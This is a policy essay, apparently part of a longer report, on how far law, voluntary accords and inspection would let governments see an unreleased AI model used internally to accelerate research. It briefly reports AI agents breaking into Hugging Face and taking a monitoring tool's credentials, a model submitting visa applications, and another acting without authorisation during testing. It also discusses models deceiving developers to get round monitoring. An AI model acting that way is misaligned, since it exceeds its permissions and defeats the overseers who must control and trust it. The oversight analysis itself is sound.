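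Aftergood reports that the project's own history attributed its security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Those motives may be harder to reproduce than censorship. Rayburn could appeal to a journalist as a good American because the country was at war and both men wanted to win. The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 thought they were serving the public by talking, and an executive who asked them to keep quiet to protect the company's lead would have had a much weaker argument than Rayburn's.

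The Manhattan Project also differed from a private AI developer in its funding. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves knew he would have funds as long as the White House supported him, and secrecy let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. A developer has to satisfy customers and investors, who expect products and news. But Engel got into Oak Ridge because the Army needed Congress to vote for its budget. A private developer doesn't need that vote, so a suspicious legislator today would have less to bargain with, unless a law gave Congress some other power over the company.

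People often argue that AI secrets will not last because researchers move between employers. The Manhattan Project had far higher turnover than any AI developer, with around a fifth of the workers on its construction sites leaving in an average month, but the secret survived because those workers knew so little. Researchers at an AI developer know much more, since many of them use the newest model every day.

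A developer could divide up its research as Groves did on the Manhattan Project, but this could slow the work. Szilard told Congress after the war that separating the research groups had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because nobody had put two known facts together. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, comparing the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". Groves thought it had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Each man had reasons to see it as he did, and no one can rerun the project to find out who was right. A developer racing a close rival would still have to take the possibility of an 18-month delay seriously.

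If AI systems do most of the research, this drawback largely disappears. Copies of a model can share all their information with one another, and they do not change employers or meet journalists. The remaining human insiders might number in the hundreds, like the 200 at OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, or fewer. If, purely for illustration, each insider independently had a 1% chance of talking to the press in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk is 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. Real people influence one another, and a frightening discovery could make several of them talk at once, but a smaller group is clearly less likely to leak. In this respect, GCHQ's small group of mathematicians is a closer precedent than the large workforce at Oak Ridge.

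An AI workforce creates risks to secrecy that the Manhattan Project did not face with its employees. The public learned of OpenAI's research prototype because its agents attacked another company. Theft could also reveal more. A spy at Los Alamos could pass on only what one person knew or could copy, but someone who steals a model's weights can put the same AI researcher to work.

The wartime record suggests that secrets are hard to keep from rivals. The Soviet Union obtained secrets from all three Allied programmes. John Cairncross passed it decrypted messages from Bletchley Park, and Julius Rosenberg gave it a proximity fuze. Germany and Japan, the main targets of Allied precautions, learned far less. Secrecy worked best against people who were not looking or did not know where to look, which describes the public and most legislators better than it describes a foreign intelligence service.

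This evidence comes from a few famous cases, which are famous partly because the secrets lasted. Historians write less about programmes that leaked early and cannot write about those that are still secret. The cases show that long concealment is possible, but not how often attempts at it succeed.

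## Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois: release and internal use

Congress does not vote on a private developer's budget, so it lacks the leverage that Albert Engel had over the Army. Officials can count on hearing about an unreleased model only if a law requires the developer to tell them. The laws that come closest to this are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Some duties in each law begin only at release. The state laws also impose duties for internal use, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act does.

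Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January 2027, uses it for research until September and never releases it. The developer earns billions of dollars a year from older products, and the model was trained with enough computing power to meet every law's threshold. Eight months of internal use is plausible, since Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. What would the developer have to disclose, to whom and by when?

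### Why so many rules start at release

The usual regulatory argument is that if developers must test every model before release, dangerous models will fail the tests and never reach the public. Release is a convenient point for a rule to take effect because officials can check the date and because people outside the company then begin to rely on the product. Such a rule also leaves researchers free to experiment with models that may never be released.

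The argument assumes that dangerous models eventually come up for release and do little harm before then, but both assumptions could fail in a confined surge. The developer can sell a cheaper model distilled from its best one, so the weaker model is the one tested, as with Agent-3-mini in *AI 2027*. The company keeps using the stronger one internally, and nobody has to test it.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began and to be able to shut a model down, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The governor vetoed it. The analysis also describes the dilemma that precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act if capabilities increase suddenly.

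Other industries offer precedents for rules that apply before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found that regulations on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides limit who may handle them inside an organisation. They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI. They thought a court could read "deploy" in most of these texts to mean more than public or commercial release. The state laws that followed define the word in a way that rules out that reading, but they deal with internal use in separate provisions.

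### The European dispute

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and a system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent built around a model. The Act applies to companies that place either one on the EU market, wherever they are based. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act also applies to companies that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

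The distinction matters for a research model. The Act's strictest duties on frontier developers, such as assessing and reducing large-scale risks, apply to general-purpose models. Most of its duties for systems concern banned practices and uses it lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and AI research is not on that list. The Act therefore has to cover the model to reach the test developer in any useful way. Under the Act, companies can place a model on the market but cannot put it into service.

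Under the EU AI Act, a model used only inside the company that built it may still count as placed on the market. Pistillo points out that the Act's definition of a system does not distinguish between internal and external users. If a developer gives staff in its EU offices an agent to work with, it arguably supplies a system for its own use and so puts it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

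Pistillo also argues that use inside a business can be a commercial activity. The European Commission's guide to product law describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context", and an EU regulation on deforestation also counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of a model placed on the market.

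That example should be read with the rest of recital 97, which supports arguments both for and against applying the duties to internal use. The recital exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer's lawyers would rely on the exemption, and the Commission's lawyers would rely on the sentence about systemic risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

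The Act also exempts some research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

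Whether the Act applies depends largely on whether research *with* a model counts as research *on* it. Until January, the test developer's staff are working on the model, which Article 2(8) plainly exempts. After that, the model is doing the work of developing its successor. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover this kind of internal use unless the developer built and used the system solely for scientific research. The company would probably lose that exemption if staff also used the model to draft contracts or write code for products.

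The test developer uses its model only for research, which is the hardest case for Pistillo's reading. It can also avoid the question by keeping the model out of the EU, since work by staff in California on computers in Texas is hardly "own use in the Union". The Act does apply to foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output. A later product is arguably the output of the model that helped build it, but that is a very broad reading of "output". Pistillo treats the matter as open and notes that the Act never clearly states that it covers internal models.

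The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission of models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the notice is due within two weeks of the provider meeting that condition or knowing that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training ends, and a company that meant to sell the model would have to send its notice by mid-February at the latest. But the Act defines a provider of a model as a company that places it on the market, so a developer that never intends to do so can argue that it has nothing to notify. Even if it lost that argument, the notice would show that a large model existed and reveal little about what it could do.

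Developers can show that they meet their duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter commits signatories to managing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. When a model goes on the market, they must also give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must cover any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. If the test developer had released its model in September, its report would have had to cover the previous eight months.

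Under the Code, the AI Office may still get some indication that a hidden model exists. A Model Report must include a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models. If the test developer released a cheaper product in June, the AI Office should therefore learn that other AI models would help improve it. But the description need not reveal that one of those models was far better than anything on sale.

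The test developer could probably keep its model secret from the EU without breaking the law. The Commission could contest this if it learned that the model existed, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and defines deployment more clearly. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer could have METR evaluate a model without deploying it. In *AI 2027*, a similar definition lets OpenBrain keep Agent-2 from Britain.

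SB 53 applies to frontier models, those trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It mainly covers catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

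When it releases a model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The test developer never deploys its model, so it never has to publish this report.

The company must still publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk in general. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the security of unreleased weights. It must also explain how the company reviews risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". SB 53 does not define "extensively". OpenAI said that only a small number of employees had used the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, but a few people can direct thousands of agents, so the number of users would be a poor measure of how extensively a model is used.

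California's SB 53 contains the duty that comes closest to revealing an unreleased model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. If the test developer assessed its model in January, the state would have a summary by about April on a three-month schedule, but might not have one until July on a six-month schedule. SB 53 does not set a date for the assessment or require one before staff start using a model.

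California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the worked case, where a rival copies the newest model in the fourth month, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was injured or killed as a result.

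The Hugging Face breach would have been a borderline case for reporting. It injured nobody, so neither the break-in nor the loss of control would be reportable by itself. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents obtained the credentials of a monitoring tool, but it is debatable whether that was deception and whether it raised the risk enough.

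SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department signs more and more contracts with OpenBrain. A secrecy clause in one of them might stop OpenBrain from reporting to California just as federal officials began to take an interest.

### New York and Illinois

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act shares most of California's wording, including the definition of "deploy" and the requirements for a transparency report at release and summaries about internal use every three months.

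Where New York's law differs from California's SB 53, it mostly gives the state more power. Developers send the summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services and need its agreement to use a different schedule. They must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than 15 days. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas SB 53 expressly allows this only for incident and employee reports and does not mention summaries. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, so if officials came to worry about an intelligence explosion inside a single developer, they could ask for better information without waiting for a new law.

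However, the act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model on general sale has customers in New York, so release brings it within the act. An unreleased model that runs only in California may stay outside it. If researchers in a New York office used the model every day, it would probably count as operating there in part, but the developer decides who gets access.

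Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but nothing about the model, so it is closer to a business registration than to a licence to train. Failure to file costs up to $1,000 a day.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a similar registration duty from January 2027 and the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its definition of "deploy" excludes slightly more, because giving outsiders access for research doesn't count as deployment either. The safety framework becomes compulsory in January 2028. The act sets no separate starting date for the three-monthly summaries, so they seem to begin when it takes effect, which is January 2027 according to *Illinois advances frontier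 AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott. McDermott places the act's transparency reporting in 2028.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. No other duty in the three state laws gives an outsider a right to see a developer's internal records.

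The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and follows its own framework, but does not have to test the model or judge how dangerous it is. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, and state officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. The timing of the audit is also flexible. If the test developer ran its model from January to September 2028 instead, the auditor could start in the autumn, after the company had stopped using the model.

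The table sets out what the four laws would require in the test case.

| Law | Begins at release | Reaches internal use | What the test developer would send in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model Report and most duties for models | Disputed | Probably nothing, or a notice to the Commission by mid-February |
| California's SB 53 | Public transparency report | Framework, summaries, incident reports, protection for safety staff | A confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services by about April, then every three months if it makes new assessments |
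| New York's RAISE Act | Public transparency report | Framework, summaries, incident reports, registration | A similar summary to the Department of Financial Services, if the model operates partly in New York |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Public transparency report | Summaries, incident reports, registration, protection for safety staff; framework and audits from 2028 | A similar summary to the state's emergency management agency |

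### What officials would learn from a summary

The newer laws already apply inside the developer, so they can cover confined models that release rules miss. In the test case, California would have a summary within a few months, whereas officials would hear nothing under a rule that applied only at release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and finds a growing consensus on making developers publish and follow safety frameworks.

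The summary might not reveal a surge, though. The state laws require developers to report on catastrophic risk, but none requires them to report how much better an unreleased model is than their products or how much it has sped up research. The test developer could honestly report that its model was secure and very unlikely to cause a disaster, without mentioning that the company had made two years of progress in six months. Anthropic's February report, which discussed AI research directly, also concluded that the risk was very low.

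The developer largely assesses itself. It chooses the thresholds in its framework, decides when to run an assessment and writes the summary. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This should deter outright lies, but an accurate statement can still leave out a lot, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" did. METR discovered the omission because it had the company's private version. A state official with only the summary would have nothing to compare it with, and none of the three acts expressly allows the receiving agency to examine the model.

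Even a good summary would reach few people, because all three laws exempt the summaries from public-records requests and require agencies to restrict access. This secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of an unreleased model could guide thieves to it. But the result resembles 1944, when only seven of the 531 members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face, but because the summaries are confidential, the public cannot tell whether California officials knew the model existed.

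The reporting schedule is also slow compared with a surge. If progress were four times faster than normal, as in the worked case, a developer would make a year's worth of normal progress in the three months between summaries, and two months' worth in the 15 days that California allows for an incident report.

Because of the revenue threshold, a company that is funded by investors and sells nothing does not count as a large developer in any of the three states, so it does not have to provide a framework or summaries. It must still report incidents, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers. A company that kept its AI entirely internal and had no revenue would therefore have the fewest duties. This is mostly a theoretical problem for now, because the leading developers all have products.

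The computing threshold could also miss some dangerous models as software improves. At Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months for software improvements, a developer needs roughly a tenth of the computing power to get the same result after 15 months. At the eightfold pace of software progress in the worked case, that takes less than two months. A developer would probably still use as much computing power as it could for its largest models, but smaller ones with dangerous abilities might fall below 10^26 operations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

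Fines are too small to change a large company's plans. California caps them at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought a leading developer must raise about $20 billion a year, and $1 million is 0.005% of that. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from the attorney general might worry the company more, but only if the state learned of the violation.

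Agencies also need staff who can understand the information they receive. New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of running their laws, so they can pay for staff without a dispute over the state budget, but California's SB 53 has no such charge. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, which even a small office could manage. However, METR's staff had access to interviews and internal data, and the state laws do not guarantee officials access to either.

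### Employees who want to warn the state

In the test case, a safety researcher alarmed by a dangerous model in February could write to the state attorney general that day, well before the first summary was due. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who goes to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

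But a covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Many of the people who would first notice a surge, such as engineers who train models and researchers whose experiments are suddenly automated, do other jobs. California's general whistleblower law still protects them, but it is mainly for reports of illegal conduct, and a confined surge may be legal. In *AI 2027*, only ten of the 200 insiders at OpenBrain work on alignment. At a real company with the same proportion, the special protection might cover about one insider in twenty.

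Illinois uses the same definition. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. That law may still give engineers useful protection, because it covers any employee who reports to a public body a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

California offers the strongest remedies for retaliation. Covered employees there can sue and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers in California and Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter.

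These special protections do not cover conversations with journalists. The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 would have had to rely on other laws or on anonymity, as would the OpenBrain employee who gives the safety memo to the *New York Times*. An employee who uses the protected route tells a few officials, who may keep the report confidential. That is enough if the officials act on the report, but an employee who doubts that they will has a reason to go to the press and accept the risk.

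### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws or strengthen them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state AI laws for three years while putting duties on large frontier developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, those duties closely follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In a document quoted by ArcaMax, Trahan's office described the three laws as "federalized" and argued that the federal government could run such standards better.

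Critics objected to the draft's pre-emption of state law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that it did not justify overriding the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but judged it harmful on balance because it pre-empted so much state law.

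The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte introduced on 23 July, would go further in regulating internal use. Developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of internal-use risks every three months. They would also have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, or any theft of its weights, within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would make it much harder to leave the Hugging Face breach unreported. A violation could cost $1 million for each day it continued, so failing to report for three months could cost about $90 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

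The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier, whose work would expressly cover internal use. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. In the test case, with a verifier already in place, the government would have an outsider's assessment by about July. This assessment would resemble METR's review of Anthropic, except that the developer could not decline it or keep the findings from the government.

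According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. For a confined intelligence explosion, replacing state rules with federal ones could be worthwhile if the federal duties were at least as strong, since the Commerce Department is closer than a state emergency office to the officials who deal with espionage and defence. Pre-emption without equivalent federal duties would remove the clearest legal requirements that now apply to unreleased models.

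The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it found onerous, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the effort stalled in the courts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of the eleven bills in Congress would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. None of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

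## The White House accord and other proposals for showing governments unreleased models

While the federal bills waited in Congress, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not on the list. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

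### What the accord covers

The accord is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack or reach technical systems in unintended ways.
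- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

These promises cover an unreleased model while it is in training. Whether they cover it afterwards is less clear, because the reported wording does not define deployment. The state laws count only access by outsiders as deployment. If a company read the accord the same way, a finished model in internal use would be neither in training nor deployed, and the monitoring promise would not cover it. The promise about hacking seems broader, which makes sense after a summer in which models broke into real companies during tests. An auditor could reasonably use it to ask about a research prototype like OpenAI's.

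However, the reported wording does not mention internal use or include the automation of AI research among the dangers it names. A developer could therefore keep every promise without measuring how much AI speeds up its research. The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, and the reported text does not require anyone to send them to the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

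The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

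An auditor who starts in December may therefore have no standards to audit against for the first month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. If the developer in the worked case began its surge on 1 January, it could meet both deadlines, and by the end of that month it would have made four months of progress that no official had heard about.

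### What the US government can already see

The same task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, has come closer to asking companies to show the government what their models do. In October a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force responded by telling companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues.

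This system should help with events like the Hugging Face breach, but a report requires an incident. If every model behaved well, a company could make two years of progress in six months and have nothing to report. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, or until about 12 February, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

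Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a separate arrangement, an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can give national security agencies pre-release access to the models that are best at hacking. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read the framework, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If the framework does prevent sharing, allied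 governments could end up as poorly informed as Britain is in *AI 2027*.

This early access comes before a launch, so like other measures triggered by release, it can miss a model that is never released. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) would make government testing compulsory for the most advanced models, but again before release. It also recommends legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities. A limit on development could apply to a model that its owner never meant to sell.

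### Rules for internal use

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, in 2025. The report describes two dangers of AI companies using their models internally. A model that automates research might pursue its own aims without anyone noticing, and a company might gain enormous power before anyone outside could object.

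The report recommends that developers extend their safety policies to models in internal use, by testing for deceptive behaviour and controlling what the models can do. A written policy would state which employees and systems may use a model, and for what. A technical team would monitor internal use day to day, and a board with wider membership would make the larger decisions. Developers would share critical information with selected outsiders, including government agencies, and plan with officials for emergencies.

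Stix and colleagues also suggest that the government could encourage companies to agree by offering help with things they badly want, such as energy and better security, in exchange for disclosure. That might work well with a company that needs a power station or fears Chinese hackers. It gives the government less leverage over the developer in the worked case, which gets its whole surge from chips it already has.

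The accord's internal team and board committee resemble the Apollo proposal, but the accord has no provision for sending information to government. As a result, everyone who learns of a surge works for the company, sits on its board or depends on it for fees.

### Telling the public

Daniel Kokotajlo objects to arrangements in which only a company and a few officials know about an unreleased model. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that secrecy makes loss of control more likely, because a handful of insiders must judge whether the models are safe without the rest of the scientific community checking their reasoning. He also thinks secrecy concentrates power, since a chief executive or a president could decide how to use the most capable AI before anyone else knew it existed.

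Kokotajlo had already proposed a remedy with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed California's SB 1047. Their article in *Time*, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), sets out four measures. Developers would tell the public when a model in development first reached a major new capability, even if release was a long way off. They would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for its intended use. Employees who reported concerns would have legal protection.

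The first measure matters most for an intelligence explosion confined to one developer, because the duty to disclose begins when the developer reaches a capability rather than when it releases a model. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress is roughly the kind of disclosure Ball and Kokotajlo had in mind. But a rule that relies on the developer's own threshold gives the developer some control over the date of disclosure. Anthropic decided when it had met its threshold, and METR thinks the company may have met it almost four months earlier.

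METR puts more weight on testing as a way to inform the public about loss-of-control risk. In its January 2025 essay, it wanted developers to disclose the results of tests done before widespread internal use. In its 2026 work at Anthropic, METR could say publicly whether its conclusions depended on redacted material. This is useful when a company insists on secrecy, because readers then know how much they are taking on trust.

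### Reporting a single number

Much of the dispute over disclosure concerns technical detail, so under some proposals developers would report numbers that reveal very little of it. One possible measure is research speed-up, which none of the three state laws requires developers to report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed metrics of automated research and recommended that companies and outside organisations start tracking them, with government support.

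Speed-up is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast a developer would have moved without AI. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, a related quantity, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, with a central figure of 1.9. That range is too wide to distinguish a modest acceleration from almost none, but the same method might be precise enough to detect a large surge. With the same proportional error, an estimate of 4 would have a range of about 2.3 to 6.1, and even 2.3 would justify a visit. However, a six-month surge would give an evaluator fewer models to measure than METR had.

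How often a company reports matters as much as how precise its reports are. In the worked case, monthly reports would reach officials after every four months' worth of progress, while a year's worth passes between the states' quarterly summaries. The underlying data, such as test scores and the date staff first used each model, would be more useful than the company's own estimate and harder to slant.

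OpenAI's leaders have proposed measuring the models instead of the research. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move those limits over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

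A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive for government visibility because an evaluator could run it quickly on an unreleased model, using a secret collection of text, without learning anything about how the company had trained it.

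Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

All three criticisms seem right. Reinforcement learning can make a model a far better researcher without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI said that its prototype's training had encouraged persistence and collaboration among agents, and neither trait would show up in a perplexity score. A developer could also easily game the score by flattening the model's probabilities slightly, which would make the score worse without changing the model's first choice of token. Human ability would be a poor baseline, so a limit would have to compare models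 with one another. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models of the time beat people at this task, though nobody would have called those models superhuman in general.

Perplexity could still serve as one check among several, since a sudden drop would be good evidence of a much larger or better base model. The absence of a drop would prove little, because a surge that came from better training on research tasks might not change perplexity.

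### Inspectors who stay

A government could also station its own people inside a developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant site, where they can walk around, read records and talk to staff every day. At an AI developer, an inspector might ask each week which model was the best in internal use, when staff first got access to it, how much computing power the company's own AI agents were using, and which monitoring alerts were still open.

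These questions are not technically difficult, and truthful answers to the first two would expose a surge within weeks. Resident inspectors would also notice things that reports leave out, such as a research team that had stopped writing its own code. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because reactors change slowly and engineers understand them well. An inspector at an AI developer would have to follow a system that its builders only partly understand and that might advance several generations during the inspector's posting.

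Staffing would take fewer people than it might seem. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so teams of that size at all six companies in the accord would need about 15. But people with the right skills are scarce, and developers can pay them far more than a government can.

### What has worked so far

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the best evidence that competing developers can show their internal models to the same outsider. Four companies took part, though none was legally required to, and there is no public sign that doing so revealed any secrets to a competitor.

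The pilot was a single round, though, and any participant could have left without METR telling the public. That option probably made it easier to recruit the companies, but it would be a serious flaw in a permanent system because the company with the most to hide would be the most likely to leave. The report also appeared at least a month after the tests ended. If AI were advancing at four times the normal pace, that delay would cover at least four months' worth of normal progress.

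Government institutes have tested models before release since 2024, when the American and British AI safety institutes examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Officials can evidently handle unreleased models from competing companies. However, developers shared these models voluntarily, usually shortly before launch, and already planned to release them. Testing also has risks. In 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the British institute was testing it.

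The table compares the main proposals. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the entry describes the most natural reading.

| Proposal | What it shows | Who sees it | How often | Who can redact | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | Internal team, auditor, board committee | No set interval | The company, since nothing has to leave it | The company repairs the fault |
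| Review under the June order | Models with strong hacking abilities | Security agencies | Once, before release | Unknown, as the framework is unpublished | Officials cannot formally block the launch |
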